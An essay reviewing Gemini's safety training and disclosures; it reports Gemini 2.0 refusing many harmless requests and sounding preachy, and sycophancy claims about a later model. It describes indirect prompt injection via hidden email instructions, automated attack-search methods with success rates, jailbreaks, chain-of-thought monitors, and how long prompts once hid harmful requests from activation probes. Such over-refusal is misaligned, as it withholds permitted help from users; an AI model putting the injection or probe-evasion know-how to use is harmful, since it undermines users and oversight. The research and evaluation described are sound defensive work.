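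In December 2023 the Gemini team said its safety fine-tuning had fixed a majority of the text harms it had identified in Gemini Pro, with no perceptible loss of helpfulness. A majority could mean 55% or 95%, and the claim covers only problems the team had already found.

The team reported much more precisely on factual accuracy, comparing two versions of Gemini Pro, with and without training aimed at accuracy.

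| Measure | Without the training | With the training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers containing factual errors | 7.9% | 3.4% |
| Faithfulness to a source the user supplied | 40.2% | 59.7% |
| Correctly admitting that it can't answer | 0% | 69.3% |

The last measure used questions that had a false premise or that the supplied text couldn't answer. Because both versions were Gemini Pro, the extra training very probably caused the gains. Google's later safety results compare different models, so they don't isolate the effect of safety training.

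Early models had written captions that broke the policies. Text-only safety examples did little for requests that combined text and an image, so the team built a second set of examples with images. It reported "notable improvements" afterward but gave no figures. For video, hate and dangerous content had the most room for improvement, and Pro and Ultra performed similarly.

Gemini's average bias score stayed close to zero on BBQ, the stereotype test that Glaese and colleagues had also used on Sparrow. That result is weaker than it sounds, because the team found that large models scored close to 99% on most tests of this kind. During pretraining, the team also had the model continue 10,000 harmless openings, and an automated toxicity score stayed around 6%. When testers asked Gemini for facts that a photograph can't show, such as a person's level of education, it sometimes guessed. It was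 also worse at recognising images from poorer regions and from outside North America and Europe.

Specialist testers found that simple jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, got early versions of Gemini to agree to requests about violence, self-harm and dangerous substances. The team said it had mitigated this in later models. Structured tests of Ultra still showed weaknesses across the content policies, even when testers made little effort to trick it.

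### Gemini 1.5 as the baseline

Google trained Gemini 1.5, which followed in 2024, on instructions paired with responses, human preferences and examples of tool use. For safety, this generation matters mostly as the baseline for later results. Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025), a short standard-form summary of the model, says that 1.5 Pro improved significantly on Gemini 1.0 in content-policy violations, but gives no figure. It also says that Gemini 2.0's refusals could still sound preachy, although the tone had improved since 1.5.

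### New standards and AI judges

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) covers both the 2.0 and the 2.5 models. Google listed six kinds of content that its models should not produce:

- child sexual abuse and exploitation
- hate speech
- dangerous content, such as encouraging suicide
- harassment
- sexually explicit content
- medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus

Google narrowed its description of the medical category. In December 2023 the harm was "providing medical advice", and in the revision it was providing "ungrounded" advice. By 2025 a model could apparently discuss blood-pressure tablets as long as what it said was consistent with mainstream medicine. These phrases are short labels for longer policies, so the rules may have changed less than the wording.

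Google also wrote standards for good answers, which it called desiderata. The model should fulfil the user's request and refuse only if no answer could meet the user's goals without breaking a policy. It should refuse respectfully and without guessing at the user's motives. Developers turned the policies and desiderata into automated tests, which they used to guide each new version of the model.

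Google began its safety work in pretraining by filtering out material that broke its strictest policies. It also mentioned "conditional pre-training" without explaining it. In AI research, the term usually means labelling the training text, for instance as toxic or harmless, so that the model learns the difference and developers can later request harmless text. From Gemini 2.0 onwards, Google measured how easily it could steer a pretrained model towards different viewpoints and values. This doesn't change the model, but it helps developers plan the later training.

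In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), Google kept a recipe loosely inspired by Constitutional AI and had people revise some answers. Developers now used the recipe to correct both answers that broke a policy and refusals of requests the model could have met safely. So a refusal could be the "before" answer, with a helpful reply as the "after".

The largest change was in reinforcement learning, where the reward now came from two models. One was a reward model trained, much as before, on people's choices between answers. The other was a critic, a language model instructed to grade each answer against a rubric (a written list of criteria).

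Developers can change a critic faster than a reward model because the critic needs no new human data. Suppose they notice that Gemini moralises when a novelist asks for a villain's speech. To correct this through the reward model, they need people to compare new answers, and then they have to retrain the model. With a critic, they can add a line to the rubric, such as "Mark down comments on the user's motives", and check its effect on stored answers the same day. But a badly worded line would affect every answer the critic grades, and the critic may miss the same errors as the model it is grading. Human preferences give developers some protection against both problems, though Google didn't say how much weight it gave the reward model and the critic.

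Using AI critics in reinforcement learning brought Gemini closer to Constitutional AI, for which Anthropic had also used AI feedback. Google credited Anthropic's paper for Gemini's fine-tuning recipe but named no source for the critics. Google also used more computing power for reinforcement learning in general and had Gemini help check data throughout post-training.

### Gemini models that attack Gemini

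Google's automated red teaming is set up as a game in which some Gemini models attack the model under test by sending it ordinary messages, without access to its internal workings. Other Gemini models score whether each reply broke a policy or was needlessly unhelpful, and the attackers use those scores to improve their next attempts. Google started the attackers off with material such as its policies, topics in the news and past problems. It also had Gemini propose extra guidelines, which people reviewed before use. The report cites work by Beutel, Perez, Samvelyan and their colleagues for the general approach.

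The game doesn't change the tested model directly. Developers turn its failures into training examples and new tests, and Google said the system could produce thousands of useful examples an hour. Google published these failure rates:

| Model | Unhelpful | Broke the dangerous-content policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.5% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.9% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.1% | 25.2% |
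| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.6% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 24.3% |

Nearly all of the gain on dangerous content came with Gemini 2.0. From 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash, violations rose slightly while unhelpful answers became less common. The failure rate of one in four, like Sparrow's 8%, comes from deliberate attacks, not ordinary use. The method may also miss kinds of harm that Gemini doesn't recognise, because the attacker may never try them and the judge may not notice them, and more computing power may not fix this.

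### Instructions hidden in an email

Gemini 2.5 was the first generation that Google trained specifically against indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the AI in material it will read while doing a task for somebody else. In Google's test, an attacker sent the user an email containing instructions to forward private information, and the user then asked Gemini to summarise recent emails. The attack succeeded if Gemini sent the attacker the user's passport number, which Google had invented for the test.

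Google used three automated methods to find effective wording for hidden instructions. In the "actor critic" attack, one model suggested instructions and refined them according to how likely they were to work. "Beam search" started with a blunt request and added random characters, keeping those that raised the chance of success. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which Google adapted from work by Mehrotra and colleagues, searched for persuasive wording such as role-play, using only Gemini's replies.

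Google tested the best instruction from each method on 500 new conversations. The table gives the share in which the attack worked. The figures for Gemini 1.5 are calculated from the changes Google published.

| Attack | 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash-Lite | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor critic | 96.2% | 52.0% | 68.0% | 40.8% | 98.2% | 61.4% |
| Beam search | 84.4% | 75.4% | 67.2% | 4.2% | 99.4% | 63.8% |
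| TAP | 82.2% | 64.8% | 98.4% | 53.6% | 87.8% | 30.8% |

Resistance to two attacks improved in Gemini 2.0, but 2.0 Flash became more vulnerable to TAP. Google thought that the more capable model had also helped attackers write better role-play. Google suspected that Flash-Lite did better than 2.0 Flash on two of the attacks only because it was less capable.

For Gemini 2.5, Google added adversarial training, which shows the model examples of attacks paired with the right response, in this case an ordinary summary. Google described the training further in a paper by Shi and colleagues. It credited the training for the gains in 2.5, and the fall in success rates on all three attacks supports that claim. Google also wrote that 2.5 Pro was still less resistant than 2.5 Flash, which is true of two attacks but not of TAP. The most successful attack on 2.5 Pro still worked almost two times in three,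 so relying on the model alone to protect a mailbox was unsafe.

### Safer first, then more helpful

Results on Google's main automated tests swung between model generations. In the table below, Google compared 2.5 Pro with 1.5 Pro and the other three models with 1.5 Flash. A negative number means an improvement in the three violation columns and a decline in the last two.

| Model | Violations, English text | Violations, other languages | Violations, requests with images | Tone | Helpfulness and instruction following |
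|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 Flash-Lite | −14.3% | −7.3% | +4.6% | +8.4% | −19.7% |
| 2.0 Flash | −12.7% | −7.8% | +5.2% | +1.5% | −13.2% |
| 2.5 Flash | −8.2% | +1.1% | +6.4% | +7.9% | +13.6% |
| 2.5 Pro | −0.9% | −3.5% | +1.8% | +18.4% | +14.8% |

The 2.0 models broke text policies much less often than 1.5 Flash, but they were also much less helpful. Google wrote that they had refused a wide variety of harmless requests. The 2.0 Flash model card gives the example "Do I sound Italian?", which the model might decline to answer although no policy forbids answering. A developer who measured only violations in English text would have considered Gemini 2.0 a clear success.

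Google then trained Gemini 2.5 to refuse less. It claimed the new models gave safe answers without getting in the way of important uses or lecturing people. The tests support much of this, because tone and helpfulness improved over Gemini 1.5 and the automated attackers found fewer unhelpful answers. But Google didn't publish the share of harmless requests that the 2.5 models refused, which would have been the most direct evidence. It later began reporting changes in unjustified refusals, for instance in the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*.

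For requests with images, however, violations increased in every model, although Google reported no egregious cases among the increases. The independent tests on hidden questions, which Google calls assurance tests, also found relatively more violations with images, though the overall rate was low. In those tests, the 2.5 models broke content policies less often than the 1.5 and 2.0 models for most types of input, and they met or improved on the launch thresholds for child safety. Violations were slightly more common when the models' reasoning was visible. The models also guessed less about people in photographs than Gemini 1.5 had, but they were more likely to guess about people with lighter skin. Google described these trends in words rather than numbers because it kept updating the questions.

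Some of the other results concern what a model remembers or can do, which fine-tuning affects less directly. The 2.0 and 2.5 models repeated their training data less often than earlier Google models, and Google found no personal information in the repeated text. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't reach any of the capability levels that Google treats as a severe risk, but it passed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks.

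### The regression in Gemini 2.5 Flash

Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on automated safety tests than its predecessor, 2.0 Flash, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025). The comparison with Gemini 1.5 does not show this decline. Google tested a preview version of 2.5 Flash from April and the general release from June.

| Measure, against Gemini 2.0 Flash | April preview | General release |
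|---|---|---|
| Violations, text | +4.1% | +8.7% |
| Violations, multiple languages | −0.49% | +1.55% |
| Violations, requests with images | +9.6% | +12.9% |
| Tone | +10.1% | +12.7% |
| Instruction following while remaining safe | +30.1% | +33.5% |

Between April and June, all three safety results got worse, while tone and instruction following improved. This would be expected if developers keep training a model to comply with more requests.

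Google reviewed the flagged answers by hand and reported that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. They came mainly from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful material, mostly in creative work such as historical fiction. This explanation is plausible, and part of the regression could reflect better responses to novelists' requests. If a novelist asks for a speech by a 1930s fascist, a model that writes a convincing one may fail the safety test because the software detects hateful language, while a model that refuses passes automatically.

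But Google was checking its own work and didn't say how many of the flagged answers were false alarms. An answer can be "not egregious" and still break Google's policy. The assurance tests are somewhat reassuring because they found 2.5 Flash about as safe as 2.0 Flash on content, including child safety, but Google published no figures for them either. On this evidence, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced more of the content that Google's software was built to catch, and most of the increase was probably mild. Google also said the model could still sound preachy.

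### How to read a percentage change

An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025) reported the preview's +4.1% as "4.1% more unsafe text". That is almost certainly a misreading, because Google described its figures as absolute changes, meaning percentage points, a term Google DeepMind used explicitly in a later model card, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. Whether an increase of 4.1 points is large or small depends on the starting rate, which Google didn't publish. The starting rates below are invented.

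| Violation rate of the old model | Rate of the new model | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.1% | 205% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 41% |
| 50% | 54.1% | 8% |

"4.1% more unsafe text" would be accurate only if the old model had failed every test.

A change in points shows how much better or worse one model did than another on a particular test, but not how often people will get harmful answers, because test questions aren't a sample of ordinary use. It also combines several policies in one number, so a fall in harassment could offset a rise in hate speech. Google gave no margins of error or number of test questions for these results, so a change of 1.55 points might be chance, though one of 12.9 points probably isn't.

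The size of the reported improvement also depends on the comparison model. Gemini 2.0 Flash's text violations were 12.7 points lower than 1.5 Flash's in the 2.5 report, but only 1.0 point lower than 1.5 Pro's in Google's 2.0 Flash model card. Compared with 1.5 Pro, its violations in other languages also fell by 1.0 point, its tone improved by 1.5, its instruction following stayed level, and its violations with images rose by 1.5. Google updated its tests between the two documents, which may explain part of the gap.

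Readers can't safely combine results from different documents. The Gemini 2.5 report implies that 2.5 Flash had 4.5 points more violations in English text than 2.0 Flash, and 1.2 points more with images. On the model card that Google updated nine days later, the increases are 8.7 and 12.9 points. Google may have used different tests, different versions of the models, or both.

Adding up the changes across generations has the same problem. After the 8.7-point rise, Google reported that text violations fell by 3.1 points in Gemini 3 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports a further fall of 3.9 points, and Google reported another of 1.35 for 3.6 Flash, each against the model before. Together, these changes would put 3.6 Flash almost level with 2.0 Flash, but only if Google kept the same tests throughout, and it had already changed them in 2025.

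### The reports side by side

The table covers safety training and its results. The row on Gemini 1.5 follows Google's 2025 descriptions of that model.

| Report | Training stages named | Data described | Safety results given | Research cited for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 (December 2023, later revised) | Data filtering, SFT, reward model, RLHF | Harmful requests of about 20 types from experts, models and red teaming; answers from people and models; human preferences; examples with images | Mostly in words; figures for factual accuracy, bias and toxicity | Constitutional AI; Anthropic's earlier paper on human feedback; Kojima and colleagues; Glaese and colleagues for bias tests |
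| Gemini 1.5 (2024) | Post-training on instructions and preferences | Instructions with responses, human preferences, tool use | Significantly fewer violations than 1.0, without a figure | None named in the 2025 descriptions |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash card (April 2025) | Data filtering, conditional pretraining, SFT, reinforcement learning from people and critics | Instructions with responses, human preferences, tool use | Against 1.5 Pro: slightly fewer text violations, slightly more with images; over-refusal admitted | None |
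| Gemini 2.5 (June 2025) | The same stages, plus adversarial training against hidden instructions | Adversarial requests from people and models; revised answers; human preferences; critics' rubrics | Against 1.5: fewer English text violations, more with images, better tone; 2.0 less helpful, 2.5 more helpful; failure rates under automated attack | Constitutional AI; Beutel, Perez, Samvelyan and their colleagues on red teaming; Mehrotra and colleagues and Shi and colleagues on hidden instructions |
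| Gemini 2.5 Flash card (June 2025) | The same stages as the 2.0 Flash card | Instructions with responses, human preferences, tool use | Against 2.0 Flash: more violations in text and with images; better tone and instruction following | None |

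## What do the reports leave out, and is Google disclosing less?

Google now publishes far more about how it tests Gemini for severe risks than it did in June 2025, but apparently less about how it trains Gemini to be safe. It names the stages of training but omits most of the information an outsider would need to judge whether they work. DeepMind published nearly all of that information for Sparrow.

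| What an outsider needs | Sparrow (2022) | Gemini (2023–2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of safety data | 14,576 adversarial conversations, nearly 50,000 new comparisons | No totals |
| Source of the data | Raters in the UK, with their education and ethnicity | Experts, engineers, raters and language models, without numbers |
| Instructions to raters | The rules that raters applied and the two rating tasks | None |
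| Exact policies | All 23 rules | Short headings, six since 2025 |
| Reward design | Formulas for reranking and for training | A reward model and AI critics, without weights or rubrics |
| Tests with part of the training removed | Versions without the rule reward or the adversarial data | One for factual accuracy in 2023, none for content safety |
| Absolute violation rates | 8% of adversarial conversations | Rates under automated attack for some models, otherwise mostly changes from an earlier model |
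| Results for the full system | Tests with and without reranking | Little beyond tests of safeguards against severe misuse |

The exact policies matter because the headings don't settle hard cases. One heading bars medical advice that contradicts "scientific or medical consensus". American guidelines put the threshold for high blood pressure at 130/80 and European ones at 140/90, so competent doctors could disagree about whether a person with a reading of 135/85 has it. Google must have told its raters, or its AI critics, how to treat such disagreements, but it hasn't published those instructions.

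The most serious gap in the reports is probably that they include no tests with part of the training removed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports a lower rate of text violations for Gemini 3 Pro than for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the cause could be better safety examples or just a more capable model. Google could narrow down the cause by training a second copy without one of the safety steps, as Sparrow's developers did.

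Outsiders also need results for the model alone and for the model with its filters. Suppose a model breaks a policy in 10% of test conversations and a filter catches 80% of those replies, so users see violations in 2% of conversations. Google then retrains the model, and its violation rate before filtering falls to 5%. If the remaining violations are subtler and the filter catches only 60% of them, users still see violations in 2%. Someone given only the rates before filtering would think users now saw half as many violations, while someone given only the rates after filtering would think the retraining had achieved nothing.

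Google adds several safeguards around its models. Its 2026 progress report mentions filters and "conditional system instructions", presumably instructions that Google adds to certain conversations. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes filters that customers can adjust, others that they can't, and the option of using Gemini itself as a further filter. The protection therefore differs between products, and a single violation rate couldn't describe them all.

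### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The argument over whether Google was disclosing less began in late March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model without a model card. Critics accused it of breaking a commitment it had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and be open about its risk assessments, as Fortune (2025) reported. A Google DeepMind spokesperson first told Fortune on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming", but Google still hadn't published a card by 9 April.

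Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* on 16 April 2025. In it, the company promised a detailed technical report once per model family, and said the next would follow when the 2.5 series became generally available. It also promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences".

Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called the card "meager" and "worrisome". He told Fortune that Google might have finished its safety tests but adopted a policy of withholding the results until a model reached all its users. He also worried that "once per model family" could mean Google would not publish separate results for versions it fine-tuned for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity. Such versions can differ in their safety training, as the app and API models did.

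Google published the full technical report on 17 June, about twelve weeks after the first release. The dispute continued, and in August 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company said it was keeping them.

The critics were right about the timing. Google was making this "preview" widely available to American college students, whereas a developer can reasonably hold back a full report while a small group tries out an unfinished model. Their charge of lasting secrecy is weaker, because the June report was Google's fullest account of safety training for the 2.0 and 2.5 models. The late card also doesn't show that Google skipped the tests, though for three weeks the public had only the company's word that it had done them.

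### Shorter cards for Gemini 3

The Gemini 2.5 technical report is more than 40 pages long, while the Gemini 3 Pro model card, from November 2025, is eight. Google DeepMind wrote that the new card contained more essential information than earlier cards. That is true of the training data in general, for which the company named sources including licensed data, crawled material, data from users of Google's products and AI-generated data. But it gave only six brief items on safety training: its policies and desiderata, filters on the training data, filters around the product, conditional pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with feedback from people and critics.

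Each item has a counterpart in the 2.5 report, where Google explained most of them. The card doesn't explain how developers made the fine-tuning examples, what the critics graded, or whether any of this had changed since 2.5.

Google DeepMind gave the safety results in the familiar form, as changes in percentage points from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Automated test | Change |
|---|---|
| Violations, text | −10.4 |
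| Violations, multiple languages | +0.2 |
| Violations, requests with images | +3.1 |
| Tone of refusals | +7.9 |
| Unjustified refusals | +3.7 |

Google DeepMind marked the last change "non-egregious", the label it also gave the two violation rates that rose, so the figure probably means that Gemini 3 Pro refused more harmless requests. However, Google DeepMind also described the test as measuring the model's ability to answer borderline requests, which would make an increase an improvement. It described refusals as still "low" without giving the rate.

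Google had also improved its tests, and it warned that the results weren't directly comparable with those in earlier model cards. If it ran each new test on two or three old models and published the actual rates, readers could compare generations even after the questions changed.

Google DeepMind named two main remaining risks for Gemini 3 Pro, jailbreaks and "possible degradation in multi-turn conversations". Disclosing the second helps readers compare Gemini with Sparrow, whose raters tested whole conversations, but Google DeepMind didn't publish how much worse Gemini gets as a conversation goes on.

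For severe risks, Google summarised the results in the card and put the details in a separate Frontier Safety Framework report. The card doesn't refer to a technical report on the Gemini 3 family, and Google appears not to have published one, despite the April 2025 promise of one for each model family. It continued to issue model cards instead. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) presented that model in February as the next in the series, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) followed in May.

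Some later cards depend on earlier ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) describes a model that the company built on 3.7 Flash, which it had built on 3.6 Flash. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* does not explain how the company processed the training data and only refers readers to the 3.6 card.

There is a practical case for this, because Google issued the cards for 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash between 21 July and 2 September 2026, and a long report on each would have repeated most of the last. But developers can change post-training more easily than any other stage between such versions, so a reference to an old card is least helpful there. Google could have listed the changes to safety training in a page.

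### Gemini 4 Argon and 217 pages of safety

Google handled the documents for Gemini 4 Argon better than those for 2.5 Pro. At first it gave the model only to trusted cybersecurity defenders, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). When it opened Argon to the public on 13 October, it updated the model card and published a safety post, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). It also produced a Safety & Security Report that month.

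Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews new AI models, counted 14 pages in the card and 217 in the report. In *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards* (2026), he welcomed the length but found the report frustrating because he often couldn't tell what a score meant. He also accused Google of switching the comparison model between Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.1 Pro so that Argon always won, most clearly on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

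Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains very little about training. The section on model training begins on page 8, and the next section begins on page 9. The frontier safety section starts on page 13 and continues past page 90, with chapters on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Mowshowitz thought the training methods sounded standard: filtered data, monitoring during pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. He would have liked more detail, but wrote that Google kept it vague "for trade secret reasons".

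The report does contain one firm statement about training. Google uses monitors to check Argon's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and wrote that "we avoid training directly against our monitors". Punishing the model for flagged reasoning might teach it to hide that reasoning. The statement is more informative than another list of training stages would be, because outsiders rarely learn what a developer has chosen to leave out of training.

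Google also disclosed more about Argon's behaviour in absolute terms. It reported that Argon follows malicious instructions hidden in web pages, code or emails in 0.7% of tests, according to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico (2026). It also devoted eight pages of the report to safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons, including how well they resist jailbreaks. This partly fills the gap in information about the full system, but only for severe misuse. A parent would learn little from it about how often the Gemini app gives teenagers harmful advice about dieting.

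| Model | Main documents | Account of safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Technical report of more than 40 pages, and cards | Data, fine-tuning recipe, critics, automated attackers, training against hidden instructions |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | Eight-page card, Frontier Safety Framework report | Six brief items |
| Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | 14-page card, 217-page safety report | About one page, plus the statement on monitors |

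Less is documented about the newer models. Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October. Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, had no entry for it in a version that included a card from 5 November, though one may have been added later. When Kavukcuoglu announced Neon, he claimed it had Google's lowest fabrication rate so far in an internal test, but he did not give the rate.

### What Google told the Transparency Index

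Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models asks AI developers a fixed set of questions for its Foundation Model Transparency Index and awards a point for each adequate answer. The *Google Transparency Report*, from the December 2025 edition, covers Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google earned eight points on the first 35 questions, which deal mainly with data, computing power and how the company built the model. Nine of those 35 questions concern post-training.

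| Question | Points | Google's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplied new human-made data? | 0 | Withheld for safety and security |
| What instructions did those people get? | 0 | A general guideline on giving workers verified instructions |
| What were their pay, location and protections? | 0 | General good practice |
| Which models generated synthetic data? | 1 | The Gemini 1.5 and 2.X families |
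| What was the synthetic data for? | 1 | Fine-tuning, reward models and reinforcement learning |
| How much data did Google use? | 0 | Withheld, no reason given |
| How much computing power did each team get? | 0 | Withheld, no reason given |
| What were the training stages? | 1 | Three stages |
| What was each stage for? | 1 | Data filtering, then training towards the policies and desiderata |

Google earned its four points for naming things and explaining their purpose, and none for disclosing quantities, instructions or the people involved. An answer to the question on computing power would have been especially revealing, because Stanford CRFM's example answer lists the share used for safety separately.

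Google described its post-training data to Stanford CRFM in a sentence that mentioned "vetted instruction tuning data", human preferences and tool use. It had used the same sentence in the April model card that Bankston criticised, so Google hadn't given a fuller description after eight months of questions about transparency.

One of Google's zeros from Stanford CRFM looks outdated. Asked how it had acquired its data, Google answered that it used "most of these industry methods", and it lost a point for being unclear. The later Gemini 3 Pro card lists nearly all the categories Stanford CRFM had asked about. It covers a different model, but it shows that Google could answer without obvious harm.

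### Do the reasons for withholding hold up?

Google gave Stanford CRFM two main reasons for not disclosing more. Details of training data could help attackers reconstruct the data or plant bad material in it, and figures on computing power could reveal trade secrets to competitors. Both concerns are real, but neither explains everything Google withholds.

The risk of planted material applies mainly to public web pages, because an attacker who knows which sites Google uses could edit them. It applies much less to safety examples that Google's own experts and contractors write. An attacker would also gain little from knowing how many examples Google used. A statement that Gemini's safety training used 200,000 comparisons, for example, wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, and LaMDA's and Sparrow's developers both published the size of their safety datasets.

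Google has good reason to keep some of its exact policies secret. An attacker could use a detailed rule on chemistry questions to work out which questions fall just within Google's limits, but a rule on medical disagreements or political neutrality carries no such danger. Competition isn't a decisive objection to publishing either, since OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should behave. Google could publish most of its rules and withhold the dangerous sections.

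Competition is a better reason for withholding reward design. The weights, the rubrics and the mixture of human and AI feedback take a lot of work to develop but are easy to copy. A rival could also learn from tests that remove one training step, since they show which steps are worth including. But Google could publish such a test without revealing those details, for example by reporting the violation rate with and without reinforcement learning from critics.

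Neither reason explains the missing violation rates. Google has published absolute rates for attacks on Gemini 2.5 and for hidden instructions in Argon, so it evidently doesn't consider such figures dangerous in themselves. The best argument for omitting the violation rates is that a headline like "Gemini breaks the rules 15% of the time" would be wrong about ordinary use, but Google could explain that in two sentences beside the figure. Google more likely wants to avoid embarrassment, though no one there has said so.

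### What the law requires

European and Californian law now requires some disclosure, but hardly any of it concerns safety training.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. Google's summary for Gemma 4, its family of open models, appears to follow the EU's template. It describes the post-training data in one sentence, which lists "instruction tuning data, reinforcement learning data, and human-preference data". The same words are in the Gemini 3 Pro model card. A developer can apparently complete the template without saying how much of that data concerned safety or what raters had to do.

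The EU's AI Act entitles regulators to more information than the public gets. The AI Office can request technical documentation on how a developer trained a model. For the most powerful models, this includes red teaming, alignment and fine-tuning. Google may therefore have to explain to officials what it leaves out of its reports, but the Act doesn't require the officials to publish it.

SB 53, a Californian law that took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. Developers may remove material to protect trade secrets or security. The law covers much the same kind of information as the long chapters on severe risk in the Argon report, but it does not require developers to explain how they taught a model to handle medical questions or harassment.

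California's AB 2013 comes closer, because it requires developers to post a general description of their training datasets, including a rough count of data points, and it counts fine-tuning as training. But a developer can give one broad range for all its data, so it doesn't have to count safety examples separately. Neither the EU nor California requires Google to publish its rater instructions, its reward design, a test with one part of the training removed, or how often Gemini breaks its content policies.

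## Which safety research can be traced into shipped Gemini models?

Google has said publicly that it applies three kinds of safety work to shipped Gemini models or the systems around them: activation probes, tests for dangerous capabilities, and training against hidden instructions. Its researchers helped develop all three. Sparrow's influence is harder to trace, because Gemini's training resembles Sparrow's in several ways but Google mostly credits other research. Some of DeepMind's long-term work, including debate between AI systems, has no public link to Gemini's training.

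### How a probe works

Gemini turns each token (a word or piece of a word) in a request into a long list of numbers, which it recalculates at every layer of the model. These numbers, called activations, carry information about what the text means, and an activation probe takes them as input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash for the experiments.

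The simplest probe calculates one score for the whole request:

score = average over all tokens of (*w* · *x*)

Here *x* is the list of activations for one token, and *w* is a list of weights the probe has learned. For each token, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. A standard formula then converts the average of these sums across tokens into a probability, and the system flags the request if that probability is above a chosen threshold.

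The researchers took the activations from a layer halfway through the model and trained the probes on 3,175 labelled examples, of which 1,928 were short requests for help with attacks. Training the probes doesn't change Gemini itself, and running them adds very little compute because Gemini has to calculate the activations anyway.

Cyberattacks are a difficult subject for any classifier. A student who asks how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 uses much the same words as someone planning a similar attack, and both requests look a lot like ordinary programming questions.

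### Why long inputs defeated the first probes

The attack requests in the training data were under 10,000 tokens long, but Gemini accepts about a million, enough for several software projects. An attacker can place one harmful request among all that code.

Averaging then hides the request. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the harmful request's 100 tokens scores +4 and every harmless token scores −1. The average is +0.67 in a 300-token prompt, which looks suspicious, but −0.999 in a 900,000-token prompt, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with nothing harmful in it.

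An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. It still missed most long attacks, probably because hundreds of thousands of small weights can add up to more than a few large ones.

Kramár and colleagues next tried a design called MultiMax. For each of several learned scoring patterns, it takes the highest token score instead of an average, then adds the results. The harmful request in the example would score +4 however much code surrounded it. But in a very long prompt, some harmless token is also likely to score high by chance, so this probe raised many more false alarms.

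The probe design selected for further tests takes a weighted average within every stretch of 10 consecutive tokens, then uses the highest of those averages. This prevents the surrounding code from masking a harmful passage and makes one odd token less likely to set off the probe.

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed attacks over several turns | Overall error |
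|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% | 30.50% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 2.04% |

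The overall error is a weighted score that also covers other tests, so it is not the share of requests that a classifier gets wrong.

Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked well too, but it cost 22 times as much, partly because the activations didn't fit in the chips' memory. The better design did about as well when trained only on short examples.

The selected probe missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, and the training data held only 41 examples of such attacks. The researchers concluded that a probe needs varied training data as well as a good design. They also trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the best version, but this helped much less than changing the design.

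The researchers partly automated the search for designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, and the best had an overall error of 2.53%. That comparison slightly favours AlphaEvolve, because the search used some long prompts to score its candidates. The researchers thought this made little difference, since the design also did well on a different model with different data.

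Kramár and colleagues' results table lists an overall error of 2.50% for one of their probes, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This contradicts their statement that the probe outperformed all the language models they tested as classifiers. The main case for probes is that they come close to those models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

### Why a probe needs a second opinion

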